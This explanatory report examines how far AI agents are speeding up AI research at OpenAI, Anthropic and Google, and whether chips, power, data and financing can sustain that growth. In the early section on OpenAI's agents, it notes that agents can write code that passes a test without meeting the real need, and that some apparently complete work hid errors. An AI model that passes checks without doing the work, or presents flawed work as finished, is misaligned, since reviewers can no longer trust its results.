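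OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) estimates agents' success rates by task length. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the rates for technical questions and for training and test environments.

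| Research task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run mostly means noticing when a number goes wrong. Code for serving models has to be fast and fit into a large system that other people built, and an agent can write code that passes a test but is too slow or doesn't fit the system. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete assignments sometimes contained mistakes that took a lot of human work to correct.

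A success rate of 46% may sound too low to be useful, but that depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a researcher would need three hours for a task, and needs half an hour to brief an agent and check its work. The researcher must still do the task personally in the 54% of cases in which the agent fails, so the average time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

which saves 53 minutes. With March's success rate of 23%, the saving was 11 minutes. If briefing and checking took more than about 1.4 hours, using the agent would waste time even at October's rate.

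Researchers evidently find the agents worth using. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as much as a full team without them, so each person would produce about 1.7 times as much (1 ÷ 0.6). The question was hypothetical, but it made people weigh the agents against colleagues, so it is probably more informative than asking how much faster they feel.

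### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses company records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Inside OpenAI, agents completed tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, after he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Inside Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Forecasters' estimates of METR-style horizons, based on capability index scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied.

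METR's formula gives a way to test this with OpenAI's published rates. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band, on a logarithmic scale, is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's curve through the two success rates for each month gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

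The October figure for task length at 80% success agrees with Naam's, though partly by luck, since he adjusted his upwards. As he says, that length hardly changed in seven months. But the task length at 50% success grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about twelve times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Most of that difference arises because METR's human testers know as little about each project as a new contractor would. Naam himself cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, which would make the two results roughly compatible. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the 33-fold gap at 80% success. Real work seems to contain many short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as instructions that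 rely on what was said in an earlier meeting.

The curve is fitted to only two success rates, and 16 minutes is far below the range they cover. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegated harder tasks of the same length in October, the rates understate the improvement.

Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone for 27 hours' worth of work, but he is less convincing when he treats the trend as wrong. The difference between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters most for unsupervised work. A project of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success and no chance to correct mistakes, succeeds about 11% of the time. The same agent could be very useful with a person checking each step, which is how AI research currently works.

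### Who has the ideas

Transformative AI may still need ideas that nobody has had yet, and completing assigned tasks is weak evidence that AI could supply them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises what OpenAI's researchers said when the company asked them where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

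The interviews show AI beginning to contribute ideas in one part of the work, though memories of who thought of what are unreliable. Researchers thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions, a skill known as research taste, but one had no confidence that this advantage would last. The way people use agents fits this account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents did more of every stage of research between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare.

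AI can make research taste less important by making experiments easier to run. 80,000 Hours reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR of promising directions found only because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea independently has a 10% chance of working, a team that tests ten has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This approach works when experiments quickly give clear results, as small tests of new training methods usually do, but works badly when each attempt takes months of a data centre's time. It also requires somebody to come up with the ideas, and people have often had good ideas long before anybody knew how to use them.

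### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this help speeds up progress is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and quoted at length by the blogger thezvi. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, measures of each team's code output, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

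METR's main public calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's best scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress in one by its earlier standard. Including unreleased models affects the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that an earlier figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest internal models, was 1.7.

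METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. The timing suggested AI, because scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called this estimate very uncertain. It also thought other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

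The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. He argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version showed progress about twice as fast.

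Ord's objection lowers the estimate of AI's contribution as well as the estimate of the total speedup. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. With Ord's figure, the same share gives about 1.3. Anthropic may also have been catching up with competitors, since its acceleration looks smaller when measured against their models than against its own past. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on the result, checked it with public data and was convinced.

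The index consists of tasks that are easy to score, so it could overstate progress on other tasks. It could also understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have not risen much faster, although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have improved faster on well-defined tasks since October 2025, but they have to take METR's word for most of the reasoning that connects this faster improvement to AI.

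AI was mostly assisting people rather than replacing them. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may change soon. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

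METR looked for anything that might stop further progress in the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. OpenAI was more cautious in September, when it said compute could become a more important constraint as others disappear.

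Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development once it reaches a threshold of two years of progress in one year. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the report understated what was happening. Anthropic has since acknowledged in the filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

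### Why large individual gains can have a small effect

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered these quick answers very weak evidence. Even if accurate, they would be compatible with progress only twice as fast.

Suppose 45% of the work, measured by the time it took before AI, goes no faster at all. This might include waiting for training runs, arguing about priorities and working out what a strange result means. The other 55% goes 12 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

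45 + 55 ÷ 12 ≈ 49.6 days

so the whole goes about twice as fast. In general, if a share f of the work is not accelerated and the rest goes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Better agents cannot do much about this. If they did their 55% in no time at all, the project would still take 45 days, a speed-up of 2.2. If they were only four times faster than people instead of 12, the speed-up would still be 1.7. To make the whole project go four times faster with agents that are 12 times faster, the share that nobody can accelerate would have to fall from 45% to about 18%. The tasks that AI cannot do therefore matter more and more as it improves at the others. (The formula assumes that people do the same work as before. In practice they also run extra experiments, which may be worth less than the ones they would have chosen first.)

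Self-reports are probably inflated too. In a controlled trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, also with a wide interval. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were probably missing from the experiment. In a survey by METR (2026) that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The METR staff surveyed, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers.

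The amount of code merged is a slightly more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. His argument holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when agents write most of it. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

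The growth in self-reported gains may be more informative than their size. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 times with Mythos soon afterwards. He doubts the absolute numbers and thinks the gain is too small to explain Mythos's jump in ability. By October, the reported gain was 12 times. People who exaggerate by a constant factor would still report the trend correctly, but excitement about a new model could easily make them exaggerate more.

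### Other companies and a public contest

OpenAI's results show a smaller change than METR found at Anthropic, so AI may not be speeding up research as much everywhere. According to the Russian report on OpenAI, the company's own version of the Epoch index shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

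Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

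Both statements could be true. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, even though the index would still rise in a straight line. Or the lab's view may have changed in the weeks between the statements. The October report is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, at least until the lab publishes newer figures.

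Public contests provide a check that doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose. METR has used the NanoGPT speedrun to separate the contributions of people from those of agents. In another note, it surveys ways to compare agents with people as spending on the agents rises. Cost matters because an agent that finds an improvement for less than a person would charge can run in thousands of copies, while one that costs more is worth using only where people are scarce, as they are at the leading companies.

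The speedrun is a very favourable test for agents. The goal and hardware are fixed and each run is short, so an agent could try hundreds of changes in a day. If agents came to find most of the improvements at low cost, they could do the part of AI research that can be scored. A frontier training run, by contrast, takes weeks or months, and the people in charge have to decide what to try with few chances to correct a mistake.

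### When the process would sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research considerably without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Suppose developers double the capability of their models in some fixed sense. The better models make research go r times faster, but the next doubling takes d times as much work because the easy improvements are gone. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ r

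If the last doubling took 12 months, with d at 1.5 and r at 2, the next three take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. All the doublings together would take less than 48 months, so something outside the formula, such as the supply of chips, would have to stop the process. If r is 1.2 instead, the next two doublings take 15 and almost 19 months. AI makes research faster in both cases, but the process sustains itself only if r is greater than d.

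Nobody has measured r and d well enough to say which is larger. METR's data on Anthropic show one clear change of pace, in October 2025, which could be a step up to a new steady rate, though METR thinks the pace may still be rising. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic's scores rose at four times the old rate by late 2027 without faster growth in staff or compute. The increase would also have to appear at other leading developers, where catching up could not explain it.

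Companies could measure r more directly, for example by giving some research teams last year's model for three months and comparing their results with those of teams that had the newest model and the same amount of compute. Teams given the older model would dislike this, and a company in a close race would be reluctant to slow any of them down. But the comparison would avoid most of the problems with surveys and with trends in benchmark scores.

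The share of work that AI does not accelerate also has to shrink. While it stays at 45%, research cannot become more than 2.2 times as fast, however good the agents become at everything else. AI would have to take over choosing what to work on and judging the results, the parts of research where OpenAI's staff still trust themselves more than the models and METR found the models weakest.

Forecasts of when that will happen differ by years. In a passage thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Todd's projection uses newer data, but it assumes that the last parts of the job will be no harder to automate than the first 25%.

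## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep up

A technology can exist long before there is enough of it to change society. One AI agent that could do any office job would show that the methods work, but doing most of the world's office work would take hundreds of millions of agents, all of which need chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. An agent can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so by hours alone the frontier-model agents would equal roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, compared with the about 3.5 billion people who have jobs. Agents that work faster than people would do more, but developers also need some of the same chips for training.

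### What a training run needs

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from August 2024, gives the physical details of one large run. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Meta used, so at full speed they would have done

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 72 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The training run took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 40% of what the chips could have done at full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, which comes to 27 megawatts for the whole run.

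The study projected a run 5,000 times larger by 2030, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations. This run would need only about 200 times the power, because the study also projected that chips would become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long. A single run would still need about 6 gigawatts, compared with the average of 477 gigawatts that the United States generated in 2023.

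Developers of AI data centres find it harder to get power in time than to pay for it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to run, so developers can afford to pay a lot for electricity if it lets them start using their chips sooner.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. As manufacturers expanded packaging capacity, memory became scarce, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027. All three major suppliers of this memory have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for one supplier's new production lines.

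Logic has been easier to get because AI companies could outbid other industries for it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into products such as phones and personal computers. Taking supply from other industries gets harder as AI's share grows, and more supply then depends on new factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic, has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. It has moved up the opening of its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027, but another plant, announced in October, will not start mass production until 2028.

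### Power and building sites

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. Power capacity has therefore grown about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.3-fold, so computing power per watt at the largest sites has risen by roughly 40% a year.

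Sites with a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment are much harder to find than land alone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic used five sites, several from different developers, so that they could be built in parallel. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as the typical construction time for a very large site, and four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster.

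Delays in building data centres are already holding back spending. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside companies were late in delivering capacity. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply.

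Electricity probably limits the speed of growth more than its eventual scale. The 2024 study estimated that developers could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, at about 40% of the cost of the chips it would supply. They can also spread one training run across several data centres to draw on more than one region's grid.

### How fast compute is growing

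OpenAI reports that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

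Newer figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* suggest slightly slower growth worldwide and continued rapid growth at the leading developers.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4× |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3× |
| World computing capacity, latest year (November 2026 estimate) | 2.6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5× |
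| Anthropic's spending on compute, 2023 to autumn 2026 | about 4× |

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, because it is based on the total traffic of Google and other providers, and the sizes of the models behind that traffic are unknown. But if the gap is real, prices will rise and developers will have to choose between serving customers and training new models. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training.

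### How long the leaders can outgrow the rest

The largest developers have been able to grow faster than the world's supply because they started with a small part of it. Josh You calculates how long this can last in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose two developers, roughly OpenAI and Anthropic, have 20% of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share after t years is

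20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 84% in five. It would pass 100% after about 5.6 years, so their growth must slow before then unless total production speeds up. With the newer figure of 2.6 for the world instead of 3, the share doubles in about 1.6 years and reaches the 100% limit after 3.7. If other large developers grow as quickly, the limit comes even sooner.

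Speeding up total production would be extremely expensive. Josh You estimates that once the leading developers have absorbed the available compute, continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Just doubling every year would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of the world's present economic output. The world could afford that only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

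Slower growth in compute would not stop progress, because companies would keep their existing chips and go on buying more. If the computing power added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of the total stock. If spending then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the next three years' purchases equal 78%, 101% and 132% of that stock. The stock still quadruples in three years if none of the chips wear out, compared with a year and a half at the old rate. Developers would also keep finding ways to train models with less compute, though perhaps more slowly, since testing new methods also takes compute.

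The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, predicting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, an increase like the one in the six or so years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. If transformative AI has not arrived before the slowdown, and reinforcement learning turns out to add few general abilities, it could then be decades away. The essay is a useful warning against extending today's trends to 2040, but the slowdown could be much milder if AI earns enough to pay for continued growth.

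### Training data

Pretraining needs more text as models grow, but the amount of text grows more slowly than compute. If a developer keeps Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, quadrupling the compute requires only twice the text. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 820 trillion tokens, or 54 times as many as the largest K2 model was trained on.

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow 50% by 2030. That would be roughly enough if every page were worth training on, but many are advertisements, near-copies or nonsense. After accounting for quality, repeated use of good text, and images, video and audio, the study estimated a supply equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens. At the low end, a shortage of data would stop pretraining from growing before it reached 2 × 10²⁹ operations,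 while at the high end, chips and power would limit it long before data did.

Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could add a great deal to the supply of training data. It works best when something other than the model can check it, such as a program that runs code or verifies proofs. Without that check, a model trained on its own writing may learn its own mistakes. Synthetic data is therefore more likely to relieve a data shortage in mathematics and programming than in history or management.

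Reinforcement learning needs tasks rather than text, and a task becomes useless once the model always succeeds at it. Developers have to keep replacing tasks with harder ones, each with a test that the model can pass only by doing the task properly. AI can do some of this work, but OpenAI's agents still need human help with most of it. For office work that takes months and has no clear right answer, good tasks may run out well before text does.

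### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, most of it on chips and data centres. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has budgeted $88 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Together, the five companies' plans for 2026 exceed $800 billion. That total excludes Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and anyone in China, so it fits Josh You's estimate that annual AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion in 2026.

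The largest owners of data centres, or hyperscalers, used to pay for building them out of their earnings. In June Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of these companies was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by only 23%. It projected that their combined spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter. In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Epoch AI had projected from the individual trends of Alphabet and Meta that their spending would not exceed their cash from operations until 2027. The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over several years, but they increasingly have to borrow.

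In November the Bank of England warned about the scale of this borrowing. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one part of the market more likely to spread. Hyperscalers owe or have promised more than $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). In July the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had found little evidence that AI was making it harder for others to borrow. By November the Bank thought AI borrowing might be large enough to push up interest rates worldwide, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

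The financing of Anthropic's chips is an example of a "circular" deal. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, guarantees $30 billion of this debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed debt, which is also repaid last.

In August Epoch AI took this deal as evidence that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders had committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. That was reasonable, but the guarantee would be weakest if demand for AI fell sharply, because Anthropic might miss its payments just as Broadcom's own chip sales collapsed. A loss of confidence among lenders could stop many projects within months, while a memory shortage would slow growth more gradually.

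### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts that extended the trend in spending have done well. In February, Epoch AI projected that hyperscalers' capital spending would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and it was $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Wall Street analysts were far too cautious, and raised their average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

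The 2024 study's hardware forecasts have also held up fairly well. It projected that data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, and Epoch AI already lists a 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 and cost about $200 billion. If the record power capacity for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow from 1.1 to 9 gigawatts in about two and a half years, sooner than projected.

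The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be 400 times larger. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in under four years, in time for 2030. But the study predicted only that such a run would be feasible, and developers may choose not to do one, since Anthropic has kept improving its models with much smaller runs.

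The study predicted that power would be the first constraint by 2030, followed by chips. It is too early to judge that ranking. So far, chip packaging and memory have been at least as scarce as power, though the delays to Microsoft's data centres are closer to the study's prediction.

Most predictions of a general slowdown concern 2027 or later, so it is too early to judge them. However, growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

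## Who owns and who uses the world's AI computing power

Five technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, but two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none and rent it instead. One manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all of the chips. How concentrated AI is therefore depends on whether we mean owning the chips, using them or making them.

### How to measure concentration

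The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest few firms. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how those firms divide the share. Three firms with 60% of a market might have 20% each, or one might have 56% and the others 2% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index tells these cases apart by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The three equal firms contribute 1,200 to the index, and the three unequal ones 3,144. A monopoly has an index of 10,000, while a market of thousands of tiny firms has an index near 0. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) notes that American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above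 1,800, which corresponds to about five and a half equal firms. The threshold used to be 2,500.

Both measures depend on how the market is defined. If one bakery sells all the bread in a village, the village market has an index of 10,000, but the bakery has almost no share of the country's bread sales. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the question is how much choice villagers who can't travel have, or whether bread is scarce nationally. Akimitsu defines each market as a single step of the supply chain that buyers cannot easily replace. This works well for a machine that only one company makes, but it is harder to apply to AI developers because people disagree about which of them compete with each other.

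### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these came from the TPU chips that Google designs itself. Chinese companies together owned less than any of the largest American owners, at just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

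The remaining owners are much smaller. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents and xAI had about 550,000. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and dozens of others own chips too. Some of these take part in "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies usually own. Such projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

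The total for the five hyperscalers is more certain than the split between them. Nvidia regularly discloses that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys, according to Epoch AI. Researchers therefore have to divide the total using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The day after publishing the 71% figure, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted about 1 million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice. If the 71% came from the uncorrected total, the true share was nearer 75%.

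These figures put rough limits on the index for ownership. Google had about 25% and Meta about 11.5%, which leaves 34.5% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The index would be about 1,200 if those three had equal shares, and about 1,500 under the most unequal split that still leaves Google in first place. Both estimates count CoreWeave and xAI and treat every other owner as tiny. Five companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but the index stays below the American threshold because no company dominates the others.

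### Renting from a rival

Those who use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly use their parent companies' chips, but have to share them. About half of Google's AI compute in 2025 went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Meta needs a large part of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

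The company that owns a data centre may not be the one that uses it. xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, for its own models, but in May 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to rent the whole site, which has more than 220,000 chips, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic pays xAI's owner, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month. Google already owns more AI compute than any other company, but it has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October.

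A company that owns chips has some power over the developers that rent them. It could refuse to renew a contract, or give its own researchers priority when chips are scarce. Long contracts and multiple suppliers reduce this risk but don't remove it. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana site alone held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips for Anthropic, roughly two-fifths of the computing power Anthropic used. Amazon would lose one of its biggest customers if it withdrew those chips, so both companies have strong reasons to keep the arrangement going.

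### Who uses them

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its median estimates.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
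| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most reliable, because the company has disclosed how many chips its main sites contain. The two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100-equivalents, and other sites and rented chips added about 61,000, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, which allows for the chance that another part of Colossus 2 opened before the end of the year.

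Epoch AI's researchers estimated OpenAI's computing resources from the power capacity the company has disclosed, assuming that it used the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents. They checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implied about 1.64 million at typical rental prices.

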